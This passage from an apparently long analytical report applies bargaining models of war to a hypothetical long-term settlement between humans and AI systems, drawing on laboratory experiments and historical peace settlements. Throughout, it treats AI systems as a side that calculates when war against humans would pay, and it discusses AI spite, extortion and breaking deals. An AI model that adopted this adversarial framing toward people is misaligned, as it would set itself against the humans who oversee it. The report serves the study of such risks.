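If a spiteful party measures the other's welfare by the goods it holds, the formula with k applies unchanged. A party that cares only about its lead over the other side has k = 1. As k grows without limit, the party comes to care only about leaving the other with as little as possible. Against an ordinary opponent, the range then narrows to the single point 0.55, and no division is better than war for both. Clifton thinks that such extremes, in which one side loses nothing by going to war, are unlikely. Milder spite still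 narrows the range, so private information, first-strike advantages or failures of coordination can more easily lead to war.

Spite differs from an objection in what would resolve it. A party that objects to the mistreatment of minds would be satisfied if the mistreatment stopped, but a spiteful party gains nothing from a change that leaves the other side just as happy.

Clifton also describes unforgiving parties, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything other than their preferred settlement. If both sides are unforgiving and each insists on 0.55, they fight even though the range from 0.45 to 0.55 is open. This resembles the attempts at tough demands described earlier, except that neither side chose its position or can regret it.

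Risk-seeking preferences also make conflict more likely. Suppose the value a party places on its holdings grows with the square of their size, like Tomasik's example of an agent that thinks a brain twice as large is worth four times as much. Half of the goods are then worth 0.25 to it, while a war that offers an even chance at nine tenths of them is worth 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41. It won't settle for less than about 0.64 of the goods, and a risk-neutral opponent won't give up more than 0.55. Both would prefer a fair lottery for all the goods to war, but the loser would have to accept the result, as with indivisible stakes.

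Nobody has an obvious reason to build AI systems with such preferences, but Clifton describes two ways they could arise by accident. Training may reward systems for how well they do relative to their rivals rather than in absolute terms, in which case a system gains by giving up one point if its only rival loses three. Biologists have proposed similar explanations for how spite evolved in animals. Systems that learn from human behaviour may also copy biases that make people more quarrelsome than they would want to be on reflection. Neither problem depends on which side is growing more powerful, but both result from how people train AI systems, so humans have some chance to prevent them before a settlement.

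### The case for moral trade

Several writers think that differences in values make agreement easier. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both think the trade makes the world better, and neither would have changed their behaviour without it. Even opponents on a single issue can trade. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control are each about to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, they can both give the money to Oxfam instead.

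Tomasik applies the idea to struggles for power. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each group has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, and it values defeat at 0, so fighting is worth at most 50 to each. A compromise might remove most of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that ecologists care about least, and keep the large animals and some of every species. If both groups value this compromise at 60, both gain from peace even if war destroys nothing.

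By the same reasoning, the range in the first case above can widen. Take k = 0.5 on both sides, where only shares between about 0.483 and 0.517 are safe. Suppose each side can change how it uses its goods, so that a unit is worth 0.8 to its holder instead of 1 and reduces the other side's payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.5. For example, AI systems might keep creating minds but treat them better, and produce somewhat less as a result. If both sides do this in peacetime, the range becomes about 0.36 to 0.64, which is wider than it would be if neither side objected to anything.

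But at an even split, each side would gain 0.1 per period by returning to its old behavior, so the deal depends on the other side noticing. If the deal ends as soon as cheating is discovered, a party with δ = 0.99 keeps to it only when it expects discovery within 68 periods. Detecting cheating that quickly looks easy for a ban on large, visible structures and harder for a rule about what happens inside a computer.

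Ord calls confidence that the other side is doing its part factual trust, and thinks inspection, deposits and contracts can supply it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more optimistic still, arguing that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish, because Victoria also has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian without the deal. Contract law can't help with this, and Ord notes that the problem gets worse the longer a deal lasts, since nobody knows what they would have done decades later without it. A settlement between humans and AI systems is meant to last far longer than decades. After a few centuries, either side could reasonably doubt that it was still getting anything for its concessions, and ask for new terms.

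The worst version of this problem is extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Whenever one side's objection can be settled by trade, the other side can also threaten to do what it objects to. Alice's threat isn't credible if carrying it out would leave her worse off and she can't commit to it in advance, just as a party that expects 0.45 from war can't credibly demand 0.52. The risk of extortion therefore grows with the parties' ability to make commitments, which also makes honest trades enforceable. Forethought also doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be acceptable to everyone.

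The gains from trade depend on what the two sides want. They are large if one side's wants are modest. In another of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get all the other galaxies, and both come close to the best future they can imagine. Gains are probably small if both sides want as much as possible of some very specific thing, because the same resources can rarely serve both. A failure to trade doesn't cause war, though. If the sides don't object to each other's uses of resources, it only returns them to the plain range of width d.

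Values that look alike can be the hardest to reconcile. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other. Similarly, an AI that had absorbed human religion or ideas of justice from its training, but differed on a few points, might be a worse trading partner for humans than one that wanted only to calculate digits of π.

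People make few moral trades today, which is a reason to be less optimistic about them. Websites such as VotePair helped American voters in different states exchange votes in the 2000 and 2004 elections. Repledge.com planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, which Ord presumes was because of unresolved legal questions. Tomasik suggests that each side may be too confident in its own campaign to give up donations one for one, and that some donors give mainly to show which side they are on. Trades also require each side to know what the other wants. In the model in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, sides that don't know this can reach a peaceful outcome that both would have liked to change.

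### When values change after the settlement

A settlement that fits the parties' values when they make it may not fit them later. Suppose humans hold 0.46 and AI systems 0.54, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, and neither side objects to anything. Over the years humans come to care about the minds that AI systems create, until k = 0.5 for them. They now need about 0.483, so they would rather fight than keep 0.46. AI systems would rather concede than fight, so humans end up with a larger share even though neither side's chance of winning has changed. An even split would last longer, until the humans' objection rose above k = 1.

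In the linear model, humans never need more than 0.55, however strongly they come to object, which leaves AI systems at least the 0.45 they could get by fighting. AI systems that foresee a stronger objection therefore have no reason to attack early, though they would if they expected humans to become much stronger. War follows only if AI systems come to object strongly too, or if the new objection is of the fixed kind, which no share can satisfy.

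A side can also come to want more than a settlement gives it without objecting to the other side. Suppose AI systems accept 0.3 because it gives them everything they care about, while war would give them only an even chance of that. Later they find a use for more, and each further unit becomes as valuable to them as the last. War is then worth 0.45 to them and peace 0.3. Forethought similarly argues that people whose needs are easy to satisfy would settle for little now, but that once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources and take much more to satisfy. So terms that look generous to the modest side at the start may be the first to come up for renegotiation.

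Technological maturity might speed up changes of this kind. People with different values agree today that health and wealth are good, because both are useful for almost any goal. Forethought expects that agreement to weaken once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue more specific goals. Even people who start with similar values could end up far apart if AI advisers and the ability to alter their own minds let them change much more than people can today.

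Distance might add to this. Tomasik estimates that one round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, would take about 110 million years. He therefore suggests that the parties divide space before they spread into it. But he doubts that anyone could keep a learning system's aims fixed for billions of years, and thinks that changes in those aims could eventually lead to conflict.

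Finnveden and colleagues are more confident, and think an institution that wanted to remove internal sources of value drift could more likely than not do so in practice. If AI systems store their values as people seem to, as a mixture of habits and intuitions, new experiences could shift them. But an institution could keep an exact copy of the original system and restart it for each important decision, without the memories that might have changed it. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, which cancels out random drift. In the extreme case, the institution would forbid any reasoning that might change its values, and so give up on moral philosophy.

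These methods suit AI systems better than people, who can't restart from a saved copy unless they have become software. If AI systems fix their aims while humans keep having children, arguing and changing their minds, humans are more likely to find the old terms unacceptable. Humans could ask AI systems to leave their aims open to revision too, but that would make it harder for either side to predict the aims it would have to live with.

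## Experiments with people: bargaining in the laboratory and in real disputes

The formal models describe what two sides would do if they calculated correctly. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the odds of winning and the cost of fighting, tell both players what they are, and change one cause of conflict at a time. The players win real money, so they lose out by deciding badly. In some of these games, nobody has a reason to fight, because power is constant, both sides have complete information and the prize divides easily. People fight anyway, and the end of capability growth would not change that.

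### Fighting to stop paying for arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the problem of running costs, in which a side fights because victory would end its spending on arms. They paired 72 UCLA students, changing partners after every match. In each round, the prize was 100 points and each student paid a fee of 30 points, which stood for the cost of arms. The instructions never mentioned war, and the students chose between "split" and "flip".

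If both split, each gets half the prize and keeps 20 points after the fee. If either flips, the computer picks a winner at random. The fight destroys 30 points of the prize, so the winner ends the round with 40 points and the loser is down 30. In any later rounds, the winner collects the full 100 without paying a fee, and the loser gets nothing. The students choose only once per match, so a split lasts the whole match.

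After each round, the computer randomly determines whether there will be another. The probability of another round is 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and the students know it before they choose. This probability serves as the discount factor δ. A student who cares only about average earnings should flip whenever δ is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Average points from a split | Average points from a fight | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that fought |
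|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The two students are equally strong, and power doesn't shift unless one of them starts a fight. The jump in fighting after the first row is therefore good evidence that caring about the future can make people break a peace under constant power, if the fees for keeping the peace are high enough. They were very high here, at 60 per cent of the prize in every round.

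In the first row, nobody had a reason to fight. There were no later rounds, splitting paid four times as much as fighting on average, and the terms were fixed at half each, so there was nothing to bargain over. Yet almost half of the pairs fought. Only about a quarter of the students chose to fight, but a fight needed only one of the two. If 27 per cent choose to fight and partners are matched at random, about 47 per cent of pairs will fight, which is close to what happened.

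Some of these students may have liked the gamble, which offered an even chance of 40 points instead of a certain 20. Fearon's assumptions rule out such risk-seeking, so it would be a known exception to the model. A student who was sure the other would flip also lost nothing by flipping. But much of the fighting looks like error, because students also made the opposite mistake. With a 0.75 chance of another round, a third of them still chose to split, although fighting would have earned them nearly twice as much. The share of students who picked the less profitable option was 27 per cent when splitting earned more and 34 to 37 per cent when fighting did.

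Students made errors of similar size in the two cases, but the effects were very different because either student could start a war alone. Mistakes led half of the pairs to fight when peace was the better choice, but kept the peace in only about one pair in ten when war was better.

A questionnaire given afterwards supports the idea that many students had not understood the game. McBride and Skaperdas asked whether the students had become more likely to flip as the chance of another round rose, and why. Two thirds of the 52 who said yes and gave a reason had behaved as the theory predicts, compared with only 4 of the other 20. The two economists admit that the question may have prompted some of the good answers.

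The order of the games also seems to have mattered. Among students who played the one-round game first, 22 per cent flipped, and 40 to 44 per cent of pairs fought. Among those who played it after the longer games, in which fighting paid, 29 to 35 per cent flipped, and 52 to 62 per cent of pairs fought. This could be chance, since each group had 24 students and one group played in both orders. If it isn't, the students kept a habit after the reason for it had gone. Humans and AI systems that settle at the end of a long race for power might do the same.

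The experiment fixed the cost of arms, but real rivals choose how much to spend. McBride and Skaperdas show that in a model where both sides choose, they arm more heavily the more they care about the future. If war destroys half of one period's prize, raising δ, the weight each side puts on the future, from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles what each side spends. Patience then makes peace harder to keep because it raises arms spending and gives both sides more reason to want to end that spending.

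But heavier arms might also make war more destructive. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) extends the experiment to this case and argues that the greater destruction makes cooperation more likely. With the numbers above, suppose that a fight between two students who had each spent their 30 points destroyed 90 points instead of 30. Fighting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of another round were above 0.6, so a student facing a 0.5 chance should split.

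The logic applies to lawsuits as well as war. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) use it in *Why Go to Court?* to explain why well-informed people sometimes go to trial when a settlement would save them the legal fees. A judgment can decide for good who owns something, while a private settlement may have to be defended repeatedly.

### When power is about to shift

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested the familiar commitment problem in which a declining side fights before it gets weaker. He used 72 students, half of whom played with a 0.3 chance of another period and half with a 0.7 chance. In each period, one student offered the other a share of a prize worth 1. If the second student refused, they fought, which cost each of them 0.2, and the winner got the whole prize in every later period. The second student's chance of winning a fight was 0.7 in the first period and 0.3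 after that. Each student played everyone else in the session twice and received $10 for attending, plus a dollar per point from one of the two rounds of matches.

With the longer future, no offer should satisfy the second student, because even if the first student hands over everything in the first period, peace is worth about 1.56 to the second and fighting about 2.13. With the shorter future, the second student should accept any offer of 0.73 or more.

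The students' behaviour only partly matched the theory, which predicted that they would refuse every first-period offer with the longer future and none with the shorter one. In their second round of matches, when they had some experience, they refused 63 per cent with the longer future and 51 per cent with the shorter one. By Tingley's one-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. The gap is much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which the students refused 61 per cent and 35 per cent.

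The overall rates were almost identical in the first round of matches, at 54 and 55 per cent, so people seem to have needed practice before the future affected their choices.

Tingley's figures don't show how often people fight under constant power, because power shifted in both groups. Many of the students who fought in the group with the shorter future were right to, because the average offer there was 0.56 in the first round of matches and 0.63 in the second, both below the 0.73 needed for peace. The students making the offers could have kept the peace but tried to keep too much for themselves. They offered more as they gained experience, which suggests that some of this conflict would have faded if they had played for longer.

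Learning doesn't always make people more peaceful, though. Tingley ran the game with the longer future in a course on game theory, where students played for extra credit. Some played before a lecture on how threats of future punishment can sustain cooperation in repeated games, and some played after it. Those who played after the lecture offered more but were also about 9 percentage points more likely to refuse an offer, although the margin of error for the increase in refusals includes no effect.

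Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared two of Fearon's causes directly. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while adding private information made no significant difference. Constant power would remove the stronger of these two causes. But Quek measured the effect of private information while power was shifting. A player who is about to become weaker already has a reason to fight, so doubt about the opponent may have little left to add. Without the shift, private information would be the only obstacle to a deal, and we can infer little from his result about how much fighting it would then cause.

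Quek also used Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a case study to check whether leaders reason as his participants did. He treats the agreement between the experiments and the history as support for both.

### Paying the other side not to fight

Side payments are the usual remedy when two parties can't divide what they want, so it matters whether people accept them. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, set up a contest in which two players spend money to win a prize worth 60, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If both play optimally, each spends 15 and expects to gain 15. Each player then has an even chance of winning, and fighting wastes half the prize, so p = 0.5 and d = 0.5 in this report's notation. The bargaining range runs from 0.25 to 0.75 of the prize.

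Before the contest, one player can offer the other a payment to stay out. In one version, a player who accepts the payment can't enter the contest. The theory predicts that the first player will offer 15 and keep 45, and that the other will accept. In practice, people made more equal offers, yet the other player turned down about 30 per cent of them. These rejections are a second measure of conflict that none of Fearon's causes explains, since power was constant, both players knew everything, money divides easily, and binding agreements ruled out a commitment problem.

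Economists know the pattern from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. Many people refuse a small share because it seems unfair. In the contest, a player who refuses can still win the whole prize, but people in such contests typically spend 50 to 200 per cent more than predicted. If both players spend twice the predicted amount, each pays 30 for an even chance at 60 and gains nothing on average. Someone who refuses 15 because it seems unfair may therefore be giving up the full 15.

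In the other version, a player can take the money and then fight anyway. A selfish player would always do this, so nobody should offer anything and every pair should end up in the contest. Scholars of commitment problems would expect the same. But people did make offers, and the payments reduced the waste compared with a game that didn't allow them, though by less than binding payments did. Avoided contests accounted for 87 per cent of the savings with binding payments but only 39 per cent with non-binding ones. The rest of the savings from non-binding payments came from people who entered the contest but spent less on it.

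So people partly honour deals that nothing forces them to keep. This suggests that the formal models overstate the danger of commitment problems between humans, at least for a single deal over small sums. It is less reassuring about AI systems, since this restraint comes from human scruples, which training may not have given them.

People also seem to hold back when they could commit to a tough position. In Chlass and Miettinen (2025), *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, the player who receives offers can commit in advance to refusing low ones. When only this player can commit, they have the same incentives as the player who makes the offer in an ultimatum game. Players did commit, but less than theory predicts and less aggressively than people make ultimatum offers. In the model described earlier, two sides that each try to commit to a share of 0.55 end up at war one time in four. If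 people are reluctant to try this, the risk of war between human parties would be lower.

### Offers that make people angrier

The points in these games are worth only money, so none of the experiments shows what happens when people hold the stake sacred. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that people in ethnic and religious conflicts tend to value the future highly, because they identify with the future of their group or with salvation, and that this makes such conflicts worse. Patience and sacred values may often occur together, but a patient party can refuse a peace deal because it expects more from war, while someone defending a sacred value may refuse because of what the deal contains.

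Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this in the Israeli–Palestinian dispute by surveying about 600 Jewish settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. They first asked whether a compromise on an issue such as land or the refugees' right of return could ever be acceptable. They classed the issue as sacred for anyone who said it never could.

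The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one version of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version asked participants to compromise on their sacred value in return for peace. Another added a material benefit for the participant's own side. In a third, the other side instead made a symbolic concession on one of its own sacred values. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, while the symbolic concession reduced it, even though it gave them no material benefit.

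The bargaining models can't explain the first reaction, because in them extra money never makes an offer worse. If extra money makes people angrier, a government that adds money to rescue a failing deal could end up further from agreement.

The second reaction suggests that symbolic concessions could help. They move no resources, so they don't change either side's payoff from fighting, but they can bring a new division into the bargaining range. They probably work because the person hearing the offer believes that the concession hurts the side making it. AI systems may have nothing that humans recognise as sacred to them, and so no such concession to make.

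Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) later found a similar reaction in Iran. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, they reported that a minority of Iranians treated the nuclear programme as sacred, and that offers of material benefits for giving it up made these people angrier. This shows that an issue needn't be ancient or religious to become sacred. The study is weaker as a replication because several of the same researchers carried out the earlier one too.

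Both studies are limited by the gap between what people say about a hypothetical deal and what they would do about a real one. Survey respondents can support violence without facing its consequences. But the participants in the first study lived with the dispute every day, so they are better stand-ins for the parties to a war than students playing for points.

Leaders, who have to sign the deals, may be more pragmatic than their followers. Atran and Ginges interviewed some leaders and described one answer in a 2009 newspaper article, *How Words Could End a War*. A deputy leader of Hamas grew angry when they suggested adding American aid to a deal without a right of return, but took an interest when they mentioned an Israeli apology for the events of 1948, though he said an apology would only be a beginning. A single interview proves little, but this one matches the surveys.

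### From students to states and AI systems

The laboratory results are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Tingley sees no clear reason why a longer future should affect officials or soldiers in the opposite direction from students, but he expects some differences. People who have dealt with shifting power before might learn the game faster. His students were also mostly liberal, and earlier research found that conservatives are more willing to support a preventive war.

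The level of fighting is much harder to carry over, partly because the stakes were so small. In the study by McBride and Skaperdas, 100 points were worth $2.50 in two sessions and $1.25 in the third. Students earned about $30 for 75 minutes, and choosing to fight in the one-round game cost them 15 points on average, or 19 to 38 cents. People may well fight out of carelessness or curiosity when it costs so little. The loser of a fight also went on to play the next match, which no leader considering war can expect.

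States also decide differently. Each student played a whole side, so the experiments leave out the factions that can make war attractive to a ruler even though it harms everybody else. But governments have advisers who can point out simple mistakes, and leaders usually have more than a minute or two to think. Half of the fights in the one-round game were unexplained, and that share is probably far too high for states, though the experiments can't show by how much.

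Even a much smaller error rate would matter over a long period. Suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a war for no good reason, independently of the other. The chance that peace survives a century is then about 13 per cent. The experiments don't measure such a yearly rate. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, the students chose only once, and a split could never break down afterwards.

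Human errors are weak evidence of how AI systems will err, since AI systems can play the same games but may fail at them in other ways. An AI system might calculate the payoffs perfectly and never fight by accident in the one-round game, yet consistently misjudge a particular kind of offer. If one side consisted of many copies of that system, a majority vote among them wouldn't correct the flaw, because every copy would share it.

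## The record of wars and settlements between states and armed groups

States and armed groups can reopen a settlement in any year, unlike students in a laboratory game. Historically, changes in relative power have been one of several reasons why peace fails, and not always the most important one, so constant power would not be enough to guarantee peace.

### Why former enemies fight again

In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner compared three explanations for why wars resume. The two sides may have left the original dispute unresolved, they may have been unable to enforce the terms, or one of them may later have come to expect better terms from another war. She found the most support for the third explanation. On this account, a change in relative power after a war is dangerous because it raises one side's expectations.

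A settlement can also give one side less than it expects from the start. Powell (1996) showed that the risk of war depends on the gap between the existing division of goods and the distribution of power, and that the risk is zero when the gap is small. A settlement could therefore be unsafe even if power stayed constant, if its terms were out of line with the distribution of power when the two sides signed it.

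Outside pressure sometimes produces a settlement that becomes unstable without any shift in relative power. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) found that "unnatural" ceasefires, those that third parties press for, are significantly more likely to fail. Suppose the stronger side has p = 0.6, and outside powers push both sides into an even split by threatening whoever resumes the war with a penalty of 0.05. War is then worth 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49 to the stronger side, less than the 0.5 it gets from the settlement, so it keeps the peace. Once the outsiders lose interest, war is worth 0.54 again, and the stronger side has a reason to resume it although neither army has changed.

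A fully informed weaker side would give up another 0.04 at that point and avoid the war. But an early ceasefire may also stop the fighting before the two sides learn who is stronger. Werner and Yuen found that peace lasts longer when the battles had pointed consistently to one result than when the war left the right terms unclear. They conclude that getting the terms right may matter more than any rewards or penalties for keeping them.

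Virginia Page Fortna is more hopeful about enforcement. She studied ceasefires between states using hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace will end at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. She found that stronger agreements made peace last longer, after allowing for the decisiveness of the victory, the cost of the war and the two sides' relative strength. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for handling disputes all affected how long it held. She also found that states usually invest more in agreements in the hardest cases, which suggests that the result doesn't come from states writing strong agreements only where peace would have been easy anyway.

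Most of these measures would still be useful if power were constant. A demilitarised zone, for example, makes surprise attacks harder. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a zone that cut the first-strike advantage from 0.05 to 0.01 would widen the bargaining range from 0.495–0.505 to about 0.46–0.54.

Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover every peace that followed a ceasefire between states from 1914 to 2001. Contrary to Fortna, they found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the war had ended with a foreign power imposing a new government. That effect faded with time if the new ruler was a puppet, but not if the foreign power had set up a democracy.

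Since one data set grew out of the other, the disagreement must come from the added cases, the other factors in the analysis, or how each study measures an agreement's strength. A finding that depends on such choices is a weak basis for trusting any particular clause.

The result on imposed governments is relevant to the question of values, because a new government may want different things from the old one. But a state whose government has just been replaced has usually also lost its army, so the effect of different values is hard to separate from the effect of lost strength. A lasting peace also does not imply good relations. *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison* (Hashimoto 2017) reviews an article by Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke, who argue that foreign-imposed regime change seldom improves relations between states.

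*Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports Fortna's finding that, between the end of the Cold War and 1999, United Nations peacekeeping missions reduced the risk of peace breaking down after a civil war by about half. For example, a peace with a 4 per cent risk of collapse each year has a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, and halving the annual risk raises that chance to 67 per cent.

In Fortna's analysis, the relative size of the government's army made no significant difference, and neither did the death toll, the outcome of the war or whether the two sides had fought over identity. The finding on army size is roughly what the bargaining model implies, because the width of the bargaining range doesn't depend on p. But army size measures the level of strength, so we can't infer from this finding whether changes in strength are dangerous. And with few civil wars to compare, the analysis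 can rule out only large effects.

Caplan also cites Nilsson's finding that, contrary to what many people believe, peace deals signed by the government and all the rebel groups don't necessarily last. Getting every faction to sign may help less than it seems to if the factions can still change their minds.

### What states expected and what happened

In the formal theory, coming shifts in power cause wars if they are large enough. Kim and Morrow (1992) doubted that foreseeable shifts would. They argued that a rising state presses for more as soon as it can expect to gain, and the other side makes concessions along the way, so grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. Their reasoning holds if the declining state doesn't care much about the distant future. A patient one might still attack early, as in the earlier example where p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten small steps.

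This is hard to settle with data because the theory is about what leaders expect, while the usual data record what happened. A textbook exercise, *Commitment Problems*, uses a common shortcut. It compares the ratio of two countries' capabilities in one year with the ratio a year later, and scores the difference from 0, for no change, towards 1. If two countries start out equal and one's capabilities grow by a quarter, the score is 0.2.

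A measure of this kind counts shifts in power that nobody foresaw and misses shifts that people feared but that never happened. In 1914, German generals worried about a Russian army programme due for completion in 1917. By the end of 1917 the Russian army had collapsed, so even perfect data on actual capabilities would show no sign of the danger the generals feared. A one-year gap is also too short to capture fears about a shift three years away.

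The data can even fail to show the shift in power in the cases that fit the theory best. If a state attacks to stop its rival from growing and succeeds, the growth never takes place, so there is nothing to record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq would build nuclear weapons, and no table of Iraqi capabilities includes those weapons.

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimates the shifts in power that states could have expected beforehand, and finds that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This is better evidence that expected shifts cause war than a count of actual shifts would be, though a statistical forecast may differ from what a particular leader believed. Beliefs also matter when power is constant, because parties that wrongly expect a shift have the same reason to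 fight, and later measurements of power won't show why they did.

### Long wars and what kept them going

Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) sorts wars by what prevented a settlement. Wars that begin because both sides are too optimistic tend to be short and limited, since fighting soon corrects the mistake. Wars that leaders start for their own political benefit also tend to stay limited. The long and very deadly wars mostly come from commitment problems, as when a declining state fights to prevent its rival's rise. In the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70), for example, Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay until it had lost a large part of its population.

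If this is right, constant power would remove a cause of the worst wars. But Weisiger includes a second kind of commitment problem that doesn't require a shift in power, in which one side decides that its opponent is aggressive by nature and would break any deal, and so insists on total victory. Constant power wouldn't prevent humans from coming to believe this about AI systems, or AI systems from believing it about humans. The sorting also has a weakness, because a historian who already knows that a war was long and bitter may be quicker to see a commitment problem in it.

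Civil wars last much longer than wars between states. According to figures Powell collects, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, only six lasted that long, and the average was about 15 months. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (2004), Fearon looked for causes other than uncertainty, which fades after a few years of fighting.

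James Fearon found that civil wars that began with a coup or a revolution tended to be short. Wars were long where rebels lived off contraband such as opium or diamonds, and where an ethnic minority was fighting migrants who had moved into its region with the state's support. He explains this as a commitment problem. A government in temporary difficulty may offer the rebels autonomy, but both sides know that it will want to take the autonomy back after it recovers, so the rebels prefer to fight on while they can.

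In the kind of war Fearon describes, the shift in power is a government's recovery from a crisis. That recovery could happen without any new technology, and it resembles the case in which p alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. To rule out such wars, a settlement between humans and AI systems would have to keep both sides' strength steady in bad years as well as good ones.

### Jerusalem's holy places

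The hilltop in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif is a standard example of a stake that people treat as indivisible. Ron Hassner, who bases his explanation of sacred sites on how believers experience them, would expect attempts to divide it to fail. At the Camp David summit in July 2000, negotiators discussed ways to divide it, including giving the Palestinians authority over the surface and Israel authority over the ground underneath. The summit ended without an agreement. The Israeli politician Ariel Sharon visited the site that September, and years of violence began soon afterward.

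The balance of power can't explain much of the failure of the 2000 Camp David summit, since Israel was far stronger than the Palestinians before, during and after the talks. The parties were also divided over borders and refugees, so the failure doesn't prove that the dispute over Jerusalem's holy site alone would have prevented a deal. By American negotiators' accounts, Yasser Arafat denied that the Jewish temple had ever stood at the site, which fits Goddard's argument that a stake becomes indivisible when each side refuses to recognise the other's claim.

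Yet people do share the use of the site. After Israel captured the Old City in 1967, it left the daily running of the compound to an Islamic trust. Under the arrangement that followed, Muslims pray there, while Jews may visit but not pray. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims have separate parts of the building over the Cave of the Patriarchs, and each community has the whole building for ten days a year. These ten-day periods are a form of the turn-taking proposed in the formal model. Sovereignty over the sites remains in dispute.

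In the model, suppose the weaker side has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war and d = 0.1. It can expect 0.09 of the site's value from fighting, so it will prefer peace if the right to pray there is worth more than that to it. The stronger side can expect 0.81, so it will accept the arrangement only if control of security and its claim to the site are together worth more than that to it. Such an arrangement can last for decades, but it depends on how each side interprets the other's presence.

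Small changes at a disputed holy site can cause a crisis. In July 2017, after gunmen killed two police officers at the al-Aqsa compound in Jerusalem, Israel installed metal detectors at the entrances. The detectors were an ordinary security measure and had no effect on the military balance, but many Muslims saw them as a claim to control and refused to enter. Israel removed them within two weeks. Humans and AI systems might have similar quarrels over a settlement if either side attached as much meaning to a rule or place.

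### The Korean armistice

The Korean War stopped on 27 July 1953 with an armistice that no peace treaty has replaced. The front line had hardly moved for two years. Much of the delay in reaching the armistice came from a dispute over prisoners, because China and North Korea insisted on the return of all their prisoners and the United States refused to send home those who didn't want to go. Almost no territory was at stake in that dispute, and tens of thousands died while it went on.

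The line between North and South Korea has held through large changes in power. North Korea's economy was at least as strong as the South's in the 1950s, and South Korea's is now dozens of times larger. The North lost its Soviet ally in 1991, went through a famine, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. These shifts were not enough to break the settlement. In 1994, the United States considered bombing the North's nuclear site at Yongbyon to prevent such a shift, but held back partly because a war would have killed so many people.

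The likely reason is that both sides have long expected a war to destroy an enormous amount (a high d), because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. At d = 0.4, an even split survives if one side's chance of winning, p, is anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.83, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 at d = 0.1.

The armistice also shows what it can cost to keep the peace by deterrence. South Korea spends around 2.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, and the US State Department has estimated that North Korea spends more than a fifth of its own. If the South's economy is 50 times the size of the North's and the North spends a quarter of its income, the two together spend about 3 per cent of their combined income. Under Powell's rule, patient parties have reason to go to war to end such spending only if it takes a larger share of their income than war would destroy. Three per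 cent is far below any plausible estimate of the share that war would destroy in Korea, even after adding the cost of the American forces stationed there.

But if precise weapons kept destruction very low, with d at 0.02, the same spending would be enough to make at least one side prefer war, provided victory ended that spending.

The line dividing North and South Korea has held, but the two countries have not been fully at peace. North Korean commandos tried to kill the South's president in 1968, and in 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. Both times the South chose not to respond with a full-scale war. A long settlement may have to survive attacks like these, and whether it does depends on how the injured side reacts.

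### Britain and Germany, 1939–40

Powell objects to private information as the cause of the Second World War in Europe because of what Britain and Germany learned about each other. In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the British Foreign Office thought Germany might be starting to expand eastwards, but warned against rushing to that conclusion. In late August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

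Hitler was learning about Britain as well. He ordered the attack on Poland for 26 August and cancelled it within four hours, after hearing that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy wasn't ready to fight. He told one of his generals that he needed more time for negotiations. On 31 August he still expected that Britain and France would not attack. He tried to persuade Britain to accept the result after Poland fell, and again after France fell in June 1940. Britain refused each time.

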